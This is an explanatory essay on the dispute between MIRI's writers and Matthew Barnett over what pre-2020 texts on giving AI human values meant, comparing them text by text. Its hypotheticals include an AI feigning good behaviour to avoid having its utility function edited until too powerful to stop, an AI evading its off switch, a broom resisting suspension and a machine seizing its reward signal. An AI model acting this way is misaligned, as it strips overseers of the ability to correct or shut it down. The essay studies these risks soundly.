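# What AI risk writers later said their pre-2020 texts meant

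## What is in dispute, and what must a reader know first?

From the 2000s onwards, writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued that a machine far more capable than people could do enormous harm even if its makers meant none. Human values were a large part of the argument. People care about many things and cannot easily list them, so a powerful machine working from an incomplete list might wreck whatever the list left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates this with a parable about a wish-granting device that follows its owner's request to the letter and kills the person the owner wanted to rescue.

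In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that people use through a chatbot. It usually did what users meant, without taking their requests literally in some disastrous way. Some readers concluded that this was evidence against the parable and the argument around it. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note above the old essay saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay was about how much information human values contain, and that he had never claimed a superintelligent machine would fail to understand or predict them. This looked to some critics like moving the goalposts, which means quietly reinterpreting a claim after evidence has arrived against it.

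### The people

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, the community blog LessWrong grew out of blog posts he wrote between 2006 and 2012. Many of the old texts are still there, along with much of the dispute over them. Nate Soares, now the institute's president, was the primary author of most of its technical research agenda of the mid-2010s, according to MIRI's *Our Team* page. In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rob Bensinger, whom MIRI's *Team* page lists under communications, wrote a 2013 essay about a genie that knows what its owner means but doesn't care, a phrase that has since become shorthand for the institute's position.

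Matthew Barnett argued against all three in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He had been a researcher at Epoch AI, which Fortune described as a nonprofit that studies the forces driving AI and forecasts its effects on the economy and society. In April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil published *Mechanize, Inc.*, which announced a startup that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs.

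Both sides have something at stake today, though their interests are not evidence of what a 2007 essay meant. MIRI wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem. Barnett's company needs development to continue, although he wrote his post eighteen months before announcing the company.

### Superintelligence, alignment and utility functions

The pre-2020 texts discuss machines much more capable than GPT-4. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligent system as one "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". It calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". A system may therefore fail to be aligned because its goals are bad or because it doesn't reliably pursue them. People now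 use "aligned" more loosely, including for chatbots that behave well. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, Barnett called GPT-4 "easily alignable" but added straight away that this does not immediately imply that smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, which an agent then tries to make as high as possible. In the standard textbook picture the agent picks the action *a* that maximises

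Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the agent assigns to an outcome if it takes the action, and U(*o*) is the outcome's score. P holds the agent's beliefs and U its preferences. If the agent learns more about the world, P improves and the agent gets better at reaching whatever U scores highly. U itself stays as it was. Yudkowsky rested much of his defence on this division in a 2024 comment under the parable, where he likened it to the gap that the philosopher David Hume saw between "is" and "ought".

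OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a vast body of text and then on human feedback, without writing down a utility function for it. The textbook picture therefore fits GPT-4 only loosely, which is partly why old arguments are hard to compare with new systems.

### Knowing, specifying and caring

Suppose the owner of a household robot asks it to clear the kitchen table before dinner. The table has some junk mail and her child's half-finished drawing on it. She wants the mail thrown away and the drawing put somewhere safe, but the robot's programmer scored outcomes by the share of the table left bare.

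| What the robot does | The owner's rating | The robot's score (% of table bare) |
|---|---|---|
| Bins the mail, slides the drawing to the edge | +10 | 90 |
| Bins everything | −50 | 100 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 40 |

The robot throws everything away. It would do so even if it could perfectly predict the owner's ratings, including the −50, and the argument over dinner, because the ratings would be part of what it believes, while its choices depend only on the right-hand column.

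In this dispute, "knowing" means being able to predict correctly what people would judge good or bad, and "caring" means making choices that follow those judgements. Neither word implies that the machine feels anything. The robot in the example predicts the judgements perfectly but does not follow them. More intelligence would not help, because it would only let the robot find faster ways to clear the table.

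Specifying means that people produce an explicit, usable function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. (Some of the texts call this value identification.) The function would extend the middle column to every scene that could arise in the kitchen. The owner has these judgements in her head, in some sense, but she can't type them in. She would have to rate the bank letter hidden among the junk mail, the vase in the robot's path, the neighbour's cat asleep on the newspaper, and so on with no obvious end. But nobody needs to write the function by hand. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) compared the task with recognising cats in video, where no one can write a rule that picks out cats but engineers can train a system to do it. A trained model would count as a specification if it rated any kitchen scene as the owner would and showed her its ratings on request.

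The owner can't necessarily use the robot's own knowledge. In his 2023 post, Barnett distinguished between a system that understands human values and a function whose verdicts people can read and use, and he had the second in mind. A system that understands human values well might still lie or stay silent when someone asks it to rate an outcome, which would leave people with no function to consult.

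Even with the function, designers must still build a machine that acts on it. The owner could have a perfect set of ratings while the robot keeps maximising how much of the table is bare. Soares described one way this could go wrong. If the designers deliver the ratings as a reward signal, he argued, a sufficiently intelligent system will behave as they intend only until it can take control of the signal. The kitchen robot, for example, might tamper with the display that shows the owner's ratings and leave the table as it was.

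These need not come in order, though. A considerate house guest clears the table much as the host would wish, even though neither of them has written down a function that specifies those wishes. Engineers could conceivably build a machine like that, with the right motives but no explicit statement of them.

The word "care" is also ambiguous. The robot that bins the drawing is indifferent to what its owner meant, but it follows the goal its programmer gave it exactly. Barnett read Bensinger's genie this way. On that reading, the fault lies in the objective. A different machine might receive a perfect objective and pursue something else. Either machine would ruin the drawing, and "the machine didn't care" describes both, so two people can agree on that sentence while having different failures in mind.

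The distinction between specifying goals for a system and getting it to care about them predates the dispute. In 2014, years before any chatbot tested either problem, Soares and Fallenstein of MIRI wrote that it is not enough to build a system that can figure out the intended goals, since someone must also deliberately build it to pursue them. They gave the example of people who use contraception, knowing that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but feeling no duty to comply. In the next paragraph, they called writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks".

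The disagreement is narrower than its tone suggests. Barnett accepts at the top of his post that MIRI never thought a superintelligence would lack knowledge of human values. He contends that MIRI's writers also treated specifying those values as hard, and that GPT-4, which anyone can ask whether an outcome is good or bad, shows that it is easier than they suggested. Yudkowsky replies that predicting human answers takes only knowledge, and that his essay was about what has to get into a machine's preferences. Barnett's post does not claim that GPT-4 itself cares about human morality. In his shortform thread, he granted that the model might merely predict human morality without caring about it, but he thought this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its training had worked.

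### Gloss, correction, retraction and change of mind

A later gloss is an author's statement, made after publication, of what their text meant. Yudkowsky's note of May 2024 is an example. An author who gives a gloss maintains that the original claim stands and that readers who understood it differently misread it.

An author who issues a correction fixes an error of detail but keeps the main claim. An example from the same circle appeared in January 2026, in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter had described Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger from around 2016 to 2018, then found the originals, which showed that the commenter had misremembered important details. The commenter left the old text in place, added a dated edit above it, and asked readers to treat the recollections as unreliable. That request comes close to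 a retraction, in which the author withdraws a claim and no longer asks anyone to believe it. An author may retract a claim because the evidence was poor or the wording reckless, and still think it true.

A change of mind is a change in what the author believes. MIRI openly reports a large one in its own history. Its founders set it up to speed progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine would pose a problem and had turned most of the research towards that problem. Soares records a smaller case in a footnote. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that an AI should act to produce signs of human happiness, which a simple trained system would recognise. Such an AI would do best by manufacturing huge numbers of cheap dolls with happy faces, and Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

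A rough way to tell a gloss from a retraction or a change of mind is to ask the author about the disputed claim as the reader understood it. "I never claimed that" is a gloss, "I claimed it and take it back" is a retraction, and "I believed it then and don't now" is a change of mind.

One person can do several of these at once. Barnett quotes Bensinger as saying that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this had changed some of their models of AI. Bensinger changed his mind about timing, but he maintains that critics have misread the argument itself. Barnett also glossed his own post by adding a line at the top that told readers what he was not accusing MIRI of. A year later he wrote that he stood by the content but had been careless with his language, and he offered a restatement that he described as not identical to the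 original.

A gloss is not in itself a sign of bad faith, but it is the easiest of these moves for the author, and it invites suspicion when it follows awkward evidence. Yudkowsky anticipated this in his 2024 comment, where he asked whether his answer amounted to "post-hoc excuses". Suspicion can't settle whether a gloss is honest, because an author whose readers really had misunderstood the text would write much the same note.

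### The evidence about what a text meant

The first evidence to consider is the plain meaning of the text, which is what a competent reader would understand from it knowing its date and context but not the author's later comments. The text predates the dispute, but web pages change. Anyone who opens the 2007 parable today sees the 2024 note first, and has to make some effort to read the essay without it in mind.

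People who recorded how they understood a text near the time it appeared, before events made its meaning contested, offer a check on how we read it now. Comments under the old posts include many such records, but their dates need checking because discussion under a LessWrong essay can continue for years. One comment under the parable, for example, includes an edit from 2015. Early readers could also be wrong, and those who commented may not be typical.

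One reviewer of Barnett's post argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's old essays in 2024 has a better grasp of what is in them than someone who read them in 2008, even if that person is Yudkowsky himself. That seems right about the wording, but it has less force on what Yudkowsky believed in 2007, because he has information about this that no reader has. In his 2024 comment, he wrote that if anyone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict human judgements about the rescue, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes". If true, that settles what he thought about superintelligence, but not whether he expressed it in the essays.

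### Why the answer matters

An argument fails a test only if its author's claim ruled out what happened. If MIRI's writers had claimed that no machine would understand what people value, GPT-4 would have refuted them. If they claimed that people could not obtain a usable function for human values, GPT-4 counts against that claim to the extent that questioning the model yields such a function, reliable enough for the purpose. If they claimed that a superintelligence would know what people value but not be motivated by it, a chatbot's sensible answers are hardly relevant. Its good conduct is somewhat more relevant, but only as far as conduct reveals motives and a system like GPT-4 resembles a superintelligence.

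The last reading protects the old argument best, but it means no present system could contradict the argument, so nobody can check it in advance. Someone who replied to Yudkowsky's comment granted that such a reading was plausible and might save the theory from falsification, and asked him to state the level of capability at which machines would begin to misinterpret instructions as he had described.

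MIRI now says publicly that the default outcome of building smarter-than-human AI is human extinction. Readers who judge that forecast partly by MIRI's record need to know whether any of its earlier claims were wrong. Barnett doesn't think it matters much whether MIRI's arguments ten years earlier were mistaken, and considers its current arguments far more important, but he wants people to report old positions accurately and acknowledge when the evidence has changed.

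## What did the texts of 2007 to 2017 say about giving an AI human values?

The main texts in dispute include blog essays, a book, research papers, two talks and some pages of an online reference work. They were written for different readers and describe different machines. The earliest is about a device that is hardly a mind.

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky opens the 2007 parable by sorting genies into three kinds. Some will safely grant the wish "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". Others are dangerous whatever the wish, and the rest are too weak or stupid to matter. The story's device, the Outcome Pump, is one of the dangerous ones.

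It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. If the pump resets 99% of the time when a fair coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the owner will see tails at odds of 99 to 1. In general, the chance of ending up with outcome *o* is proportional to

P(*o*) × (1 − r(*o*)),

where P(*o*) is the outcome's ordinary probability and r(*o*) its reset probability. Yudkowsky calls the owner's schedule of reset probabilities the "future function". It does the work of a utility function, since it makes the outcomes it favours more likely, however strange they are.

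The owner uses a wheelchair, and their mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump takes no instructions in English, so the owner holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders, which the scanners match to her and then extend to her whole body. The owner sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, rapidly increasing that distance. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the owner presses it is almost certain to be reset. But a burning beam crushes the owner to death before they can press it, and the function doesn't penalise this because it penalises only the press.

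If the owner tries again and rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new exception prevents only a disaster that somebody has thought of, and Yudkowsky writes that the wish is turning into "a giant lookup table" of the owner's judgements.

Yudkowsky then argues that human values are complex. The owner wants the mother alive, but also unburned, not traumatised, and still in touch with the people she knows. Saving her at the cost of the family dog would be acceptable, though saving the dog as well would be better. Yudkowsky also asks whether it would be acceptable to sacrifice a convicted murderer, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. He grants that all these judgements have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a description of finite length could reproduce them. But "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small",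 and he holds that people's values do not reduce to happiness or reproductive fitness. From this he draws the essay's main claim, that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

This is a strong claim about specifying what the owner wants. The essay discusses much less whether a machine could know what the owner wants, because the pump can match shapes but has no model of what its owner thinks. More intelligent genies appear in passing, and their intelligence lets them find routes that the owner would never imagine. The 2007 text (the note above it dates from 2024) doesn't settle whether such a genie could predict what the owner would think of those routes.

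Yudkowsky writes that a safe genie "must share the same values that led you to make the wish". The genie must therefore care about those values itself and choose according to them. The only reason the essay gives for why it would be hard to give a genie these values is how much there is to give it.

### Smiles and tanks

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (August 2008) disputes the idea that a clever enough machine would recognise what people want. In 2001, Hibbard had proposed an AI that acts to produce signs of human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and "will certainly not be fooled". The essay is Yudkowsky's reply to that answer.

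He starts with a story about the US Army, though he says he never found its original source. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly sorts 100 new photographs. When the Pentagon tests it on other pictures, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather.

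The same thing could happen with smiles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. A few labelled photographs rule out only some of these divisions. If the training pictures contain no molecular smiley faces, a concept that counts them as smiles fits the pictures as well as one that doesn't, and which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises.

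Better pattern recognition would not necessarily fix this, because people use their values to decide where some boundaries lie. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support became the subject of a moral dispute. A machine trained on labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn from them whether ending her life support would be murder, because nobody labelling those pictures would have needed to consider the question.

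Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a machine that is safe and good for people. He writes that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", while novices think the difficulty is forcing a machine to obey when it would rather follow its own desires.

Of all these texts, this essay comes closest to saying that a machine would fail to grasp a human concept. Its claim is about a machine that has only labelled examples from which to learn the concept that will become its goal. The essay doesn't discuss whether the same machine, after years of studying people, could also predict that Hibbard would reject the tiny faces.

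It ends with a different failure, in which the machine learns the intended concept correctly but people want more than that concept covers. Suppose Hibbard managed to convey exactly which human expressions he would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it would get smiles by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them.

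### Understanding without a motive

In his genie essay of September 2013, Bensinger argues that a machine might fully understand an instruction to be friendly and still have no motive to follow it. He even expects a superintelligence to understand its owner's meaning better than the owner does. He is answering the argument that a machine unable to understand the instruction would be too stupid to be dangerous, and that one able to understand it would only need to be given it.

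But Bensinger distinguishes the superintelligence from the "seed", the simpler program that people write, which then improves itself. The programmers have to choose the seed's utility function before there is any superintelligence to consult. In a passage that *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes, he writes that the programmer's "imperfect understanding remains the causal basis of the fully-grown superintelligence's actions". The superintelligence could see the programmer's mistake but would have no reason to correct it.

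Bensinger's essay covers more than its title suggests. He warns that the seed AI may be too simple to grasp what its programmers mean, and that getting it to understand human language might be as hard as programming the right values directly. He also expects feedback from the world to improve machines' intelligence much more readily than their answers to ethical dilemmas. He adds that if somebody found code that made a machine care about its programmers' true intentions, that code would be the solution. Specifying values and making the machine care about them are almost the same task here, because the machine cares about whatever function the programmers manage to write.

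Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the same situation "perverse instantiation", in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way its programmers never wanted. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) quotes two of his examples. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into constant smiles, and one told to make them happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom imagines a reader objecting that a superintelligence must know that nobody meant this. He answers that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but that its final goal is happiness as the code represents it, not what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the code.

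Bostrom therefore denies that a superintelligence would lack the knowledge. He locates the original error in the code, and says it goes uncorrected because the machine is indifferent to its makers' intentions. Bostrom does not say here whether a machine could have understood happiness earlier, when the programmers were writing that code.

MIRI's research agenda, written by Soares and Fallenstein in the same year, also distinguishes understanding a goal from pursuing it. Its main illustration is a superintelligence that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnapping test subjects. Its operators wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", a condition that relies on cultural context and shared human knowledge. The version that Barnett quotes and dates to 2017 calls the operators' intentions a "complex, vague, fuzzy, context-dependent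 notion".

The paper calls writing out these intentions in full by hand "implausible if not impossible". It then says that engineers could build agents to "inductively learn values from training data", so it left open the possibility that a machine might learn what people could not plausibly specify.

### Learning values

Soares's paper on value learning takes up that second possibility. Barnett quotes a passage in which Soares calls human preferences "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory" and writes that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human" would be "no easy task". In the task Soares describes, the model of a human already exists, and the remaining work is to get the preferences out of it in a form that is safe to use. This is very close to what Barnett means by specification. But "no easy task" is mild wording that leaves room for success and doesn't indicate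 how hard the task would be compared with the rest of alignment.

By the end of 2015, the problem had a name and its own entry on Arbital, a reference website to which Yudkowsky contributed. *Value identification problem*, which he last edited that December, defines it as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and distinguishing them from other outcomes. The stated aim is to convey this distinction to the agent, rather than to give people a function they could consult themselves, though they might find one useful. The entry lists complexity of value as a central difficulty.

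Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an undated page, uses a comparison to evolution to explain why a machine that is good at learning facts would not pick up good values in the same way. Natural selection shaped human brains to get certain practical questions right, which gave them a general ability to find things out, and that ability later produced general relativity. An AI trained on many factual problems should acquire the same ability. Values, according to the thesis, have no simple core of that kind. LessWrong's entry, *complexity of value*, says engineers could therefore train an AI to do good things on problems A, B and C, and it "may do the wrong thing on D".

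What people approve of is a matter of fact, so on this account a capable machine should learn to predict human judgements along with everything else, but it still might not act on them in unfamiliar situations.

### The broom and the cauldron

MIRI's best-known example of a badly specified goal comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom floods the workshop. The scene appears in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in May 2016, and in its *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* (2017), the text of a talk Soares gave at Google.

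Soares imagines that Mickey writes the broom's program, starting with this utility function:

U(broom) = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty.

The program picks an action with a high expected score. No outcome scores more than 1, so the broom gets no extra points for extra buckets. It keeps pouring because there is always some chance that the cauldron isn't full. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so more water makes success a little more likely.

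Mickey cares about other things too. Soares writes out part of what his function would look like:

- 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty
- −10 if the workshop is flooded
- +0.2 if it's funny
- −1,000,000 if someone gets killed
- "and a whole lot more"

Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full (Soares's figure), and that pouring until the room floods would raise this to 99.99% (an invented figure). Suppose also that the flood is funny and nobody gets hurt.

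| Action | Chance that the cauldron is full | Broom's expected score | Mickey's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Pour until the room floods | 99.99% | 0.9999 | 0.9999 − 10 + 0.2 = −8.8001 |

The broom floods the room to gain 0.0009, and Mickey loses almost 10. If the extra pouring had carried even a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone, that risk alone would have cancelled the entire value of a full cauldron for Mickey, but the broom would have ignored it.

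Soares blames the missing terms, above all the ones for flooding and death, and the fact that the broom maximises an expected score. Maximising makes a seemingly small, finite job endless, because the broom can always make success slightly more probable. Putting the flooding term back would prevent this particular flood, but a machine that maximises so hard would soon cause some other problem Mickey had forgotten to rule out. Soares stresses that the broom never rebels. It follows a faulty specification exactly, and "pursued the objectives it was programmed with too effectively".

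Could Mickey add an off switch? Suppose the function rewards a full cauldron while the button is off and rewards being suspended while it is on. If being suspended is the easier way to score, the broom will try to get someone to press the button, and if filling the cauldron is easier, it will try to stop them. Researchers at MIRI tried to remove both incentives by adding a correction to the score for being suspended:

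θ = max E[U(normal)] − max E[U(suspend)].

Here E[U(normal)] is the expected score for filling the cauldron and E[U(suspend)] is the expected score for being suspended. The correction makes the best achievable result equally good whether the button is on or off. But the broom then behaves as though nobody will ever press the button. It won't tamper with the button, but it will approve an update that deletes the code connecting the button to anything. Soares said no one had yet found a method with all the desired properties, even for a machine whose only job was to fill a cauldron.

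### A machine that knows it will be corrected

In his 2016 talk Yudkowsky also told a fable about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy. When it becomes cleverer, it proposes injecting them with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. After another upgrade it considers altering people's brains to produce their own opiates. By then it can model the programmers well enough to realise that "this is not what the programmers want", and that they would edit its utility function if they found out, so it behaves reassuringly until it is too powerful to stop.

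Yudkowsky said he meant this as an illustration, not as the most likely outcome. In the story, the machine learns what humans want before the catastrophe, and that knowledge helps cause it. The original fault is a function that counts only smiles. Yudkowsky uses the term "edge instantiation" for cases where a machine optimises such a function very hard and ends up at an extreme, here the smallest smiles that still count. The heroin episode illustrates another of his terms, the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which a machine that is forbidden to do one thing does the most similar thing that the ban doesn't cover.

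Yudkowsky also discussed the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to give a machine the goal of compressing data about its environment, on the grounds that science and art both do this. Yudkowsky pointed out a much better way to achieve that goal, which Schmidhuber had overlooked. The machine could build a device that encrypts long streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key, at which point the apparently random data could be compressed to almost nothing.

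### Pointing the machine at its goal

Soares gave more attention than any of the earlier texts did to what happens after people have worked out what they value. Soares argued that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow instructions in ordinary English just because it understood them. Its model of the world may contain a great deal of information about human language and concepts, but that does not mean the information will "leak out" and change its objective.

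A false belief tends to lower a machine's score on its objective, which gives the machine a reason to correct the belief. A wrong objective does not lower the score, because the machine measures success by that objective.

He listed three problems with asking a machine to "do what I mean". Nobody knew how to express the idea precisely in code. A machine might do what people mean only because it served some other goal, and stop when it found a better way to reach that goal. And a machine trained towards the idea might learn something that matched it during training but differed badly from it in other circumstances.

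Barnett's post relies heavily on one sentence of the talk, which says that the critical work lies mostly "in designing an effective value learning process" and in making sure the machine's search for actions is "correctly hooked up" to the result. That sentence names both jobs, so it is good evidence that Soares had not reduced the problem to making the machine care. But he then gives more weight to the second job, saying that this part of the diagram contains what he views as the "most neglected, tractable, and important safety problems".

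His reason came from biology. Natural selection optimised human brains only for genetic fitness, yet people ended up wanting love, beauty and good food. If engineers trained a machine without understanding its insides, he expected it likewise to acquire goals that matched the intended ones in training but differed from them later. He thought the most important part of the alignment problem was being able to "crack open the hood" and check what the machine was aiming at. This failure could occur even if the engineers were training the machine towards a perfect objective, whereas the broom's problem was that it faithfully adopted a poor one.

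A footnote to the talk returns to the comparison with recognising cats and calls it "plausible" that people could specify a system able to learn what they value. This is a more hopeful view of specification than the broom example might suggest.

*The problem of ‘fully updated deference’*, an Arbital page that describes the state of the field in 2017, describes a flaw in a related plan to keep an AI correctable by leaving it unsure about its own goals. Suppose the AI believes that one of three utility functions is the true one and that humans know which. Under the plan, it starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, concludes that it picked the wrong function, and lets them turn it off. But the AI has a better option. It could avoid being switched off, study people until it has learned all it can about which function is right, and then pursue that function itself,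 since it would no longer have a reason to defer to anyone.

In this argument, the plan fails because the AI is an excellent student of human behaviour. The goals it infers still depend on the rule it started with for turning evidence into goals. The page calls this rule a meta-utility function, written ΔU, and calls what people truly value V. If people could write a ΔU that reliably produced V from the evidence, they would not need to write V. According to the page, the shortest such ΔU is plausibly much simpler than V, which somewhat weakens the argument from complexity. But "as of 2017, nobody has yet floated any formal proposal" that critics had not immediately shot down.

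Given the right meta-utility function, ΔU, aligning a superintelligence would reduce to "the problem of building an AI with that meta-utility function". The page treats this as a separate problem and does not say how hard it would be.

### The texts compared

In the table, "asserts" means that a text presents the difficulty as real, and "denies" means that it presents the difficulty as no obstacle. An AI's failure to care counts regardless of the cause.

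| Text | Date | Knowing | Specifying | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* | 2007 | Leaves open | Asserts | Leaves open; a safe genie must share its owner's values |
| *Magical Categories* | 2008 | Asserts for a learner with only labelled examples; otherwise leaves open | Asserts | Denies that forcing a machine to obey is the real problem |
| Bensinger's genie essay | 2013 | Denies for a superintelligence; asserts for the seed | Asserts | Asserts |
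| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, on perverse instantiation | 2014 | Denies for a superintelligence | Asserts | Asserts |
| Soares and Fallenstein's agenda | 2014 | Leaves open; knowing would not be enough | Asserts for values written by hand; thinks learning them possible | Asserts |
| Soares's value learning paper | 2015 | Leaves open; the quoted passage starts from a model of a human | Asserts | Asserts; the machine may seize its reward signal |
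| *Value identification problem* | 2015 | Leaves open | Asserts | Leaves open |
| Yudkowsky's Stanford talk | 2016 | Denies for a sufficiently capable machine | Asserts | Asserts |
| Soares's Google talk | 2017 | Denies for a smarter-than-human machine | Asserts; thinks learning values plausible | Asserts, and gives it the most weight |
| *The problem of ‘fully updated deference’* | 2017 | Denies, given the right ΔU | Asserts | Leaves open |

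## What did the authors say in 2023 they had meant, and what was the objection?

The reply that critics had misread MIRI is older than ChatGPT. In October 2022, about six weeks before its release, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published a set of counterarguments to the usual case that AI could destroy humanity. In the comments, readers argued about how well neural networks had learned what human faces look like. One commenter couldn't see what this had to do with alignment, and wrote that the problem "was never that the AI won't learn human values" but that it wouldn't care about them.

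A critic in the thread agreed that a superintelligence would learn human values, but argued that people have to give a machine its goals while it is still weak enough for them to change it, so anything it learned later would come too late to help. When Yudkowsky wrote his early essays, the critic said, nobody could assume that a machine would have an accurate model of human values by that stage, and MIRI's circle had counted this as part of the problem.

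The critic and MIRI's defender argued about Hibbard's proposal to train a machine on signs of human happiness. The critic pointed out that "learning human values" can mean either that people train a model of happiness and make it the machine's goal, as Hibbard wanted, or that a machine learns about people on its own as it learns about the world. When Yudkowsky predicted a galaxy full of tiny smiley faces, he was predicting that Hibbard's training would produce a bad model. MIRI's defender kept answering that the finished superintelligence would know what people wanted and not care. That may be true, but whether the training would have worked is a separate question.

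The defender claimed to have explained this about once every two weeks for a decade, and cited Bensinger's 2013 essay to show that the point was old. Then a commenter called Zack brought up *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky had called the real problem one of communication. Zack took this to mean that the machine won't care about what is good because it won't know what "good" means. On that reading, if labelled examples can't teach it the meaning, it will look for plans that score highly on something else. Zack also thought that one passage had aged badly, because Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of getting a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, and AlphaZero later learned in roughly that way from games against itself. The defender objected that DeepMind's game-playing programs also search through possible moves. A reply quoted DeepMind's results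 for the board game Go, where a network that did no searching won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program of solid amateur strength.

The defender conceded that these were better quotations and that Yudkowsky's view might have shifted between 2008 and 2013. By the end of the thread, three separate worries had replaced "never". The first was that weak systems would struggle to learn a concept as hard as happiness. The second was that people would have lost control of a machine's training by the time it understood what they want. The third was that nobody knew how to make a machine pursue a goal, even a perfectly clear one. Only the third does not depend on what the machine knows or when it learns it.

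The defender also found an old exchange between Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. Yudkowsky wrote there that an unfriendly machine's models of human moral reasoning would be "highly empirically accurate" if the machine was highly intelligent. The machine would use these models to work out what it could make people believe. It would never work out what people would think right if they knew all the facts, because real people don't know all the facts and the answer wouldn't help to predict them. This supports the later explanation better than remembered conversations do, because Yudkowsky himself describes a machine that combines accurate prediction with bad goals. But he was describing a machine that was already fairly powerful, and the critic had asked about weaker ones.

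### Barnett's argument

A year later, Barnett tried to separate these questions. Reduced to its steps, the argument of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* runs as follows:

1. MIRI's writers always expected a superintelligence to understand human values.
2. They also thought that people would find it hard to obtain an explicit function that rates outcomes as humans would.
3. They gave this as one of the reasons why alignment is hard.
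4. A function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would be good enough.
5. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, because anyone can ask it about an outcome and read the answer.
6. So part of the problem is easier than MIRI's writers thought, and they should be somewhat more optimistic about alignment as a whole.

Barnett supported the claim that specification was hard with the original wording, such as Soares's remark that extracting preferences would be "no easy task". To show that MIRI treated this difficulty as a reason for pessimism, he cited a post in which Yudkowsky derived a "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness" from five theses, including the complexity of value. Yudkowsky's phrase refers to the extra work needed to make an AI good for people, beyond the work of making one at all. Barnett also cited the 2016 Stanford talk, in which Yudkowsky asks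 why anyone should expect alignment to be hard and then tells the fable of the AI that maximises smiles.

Barnett expected some readers to answer that avoiding catastrophe takes better judgement than an ordinary person's. He called that standard unreasonable and inconsistent with the old essays. The 2007 parable is about the judgements that "you would make", which an ordinary brain already contains. Yudkowsky had also proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which a machine does what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, but Barnett read this as a hope for the best case, not a condition of survival. He cited a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky said that by alignment he meant only a machine that doesn't kill practically everyone, but an essay written that late is weak evidence of the standard Yudkowsky had in mind in 2007. Even a modest aim might require a very accurate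 function if a powerful machine is going to search for the outcomes that the function rates highest.

Barnett relied on what anyone could find out by talking to GPT-4, not on an experiment. He offered to bet against people who doubted that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as humans. He observed that GPT-4 answers moral questions sensibly and that it does what users mean. Its answers bear directly on whether people now have a function they can consult to judge outcomes. Its behavior is evidence about what motivates the model, which he said he wasn't arguing about. One commenter nevertheless thought the behavior was the stronger evidence, and complained that Yudkowsky had responded only to the point about answers.

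Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked Barnett how people would use such a function. Barnett's rough plan was to ask a model whether outcomes are good, use its answers to reward an AI agent during training, and combine this with a solution to inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its training was meant to teach. He thought this general strategy was more likely than not to work.

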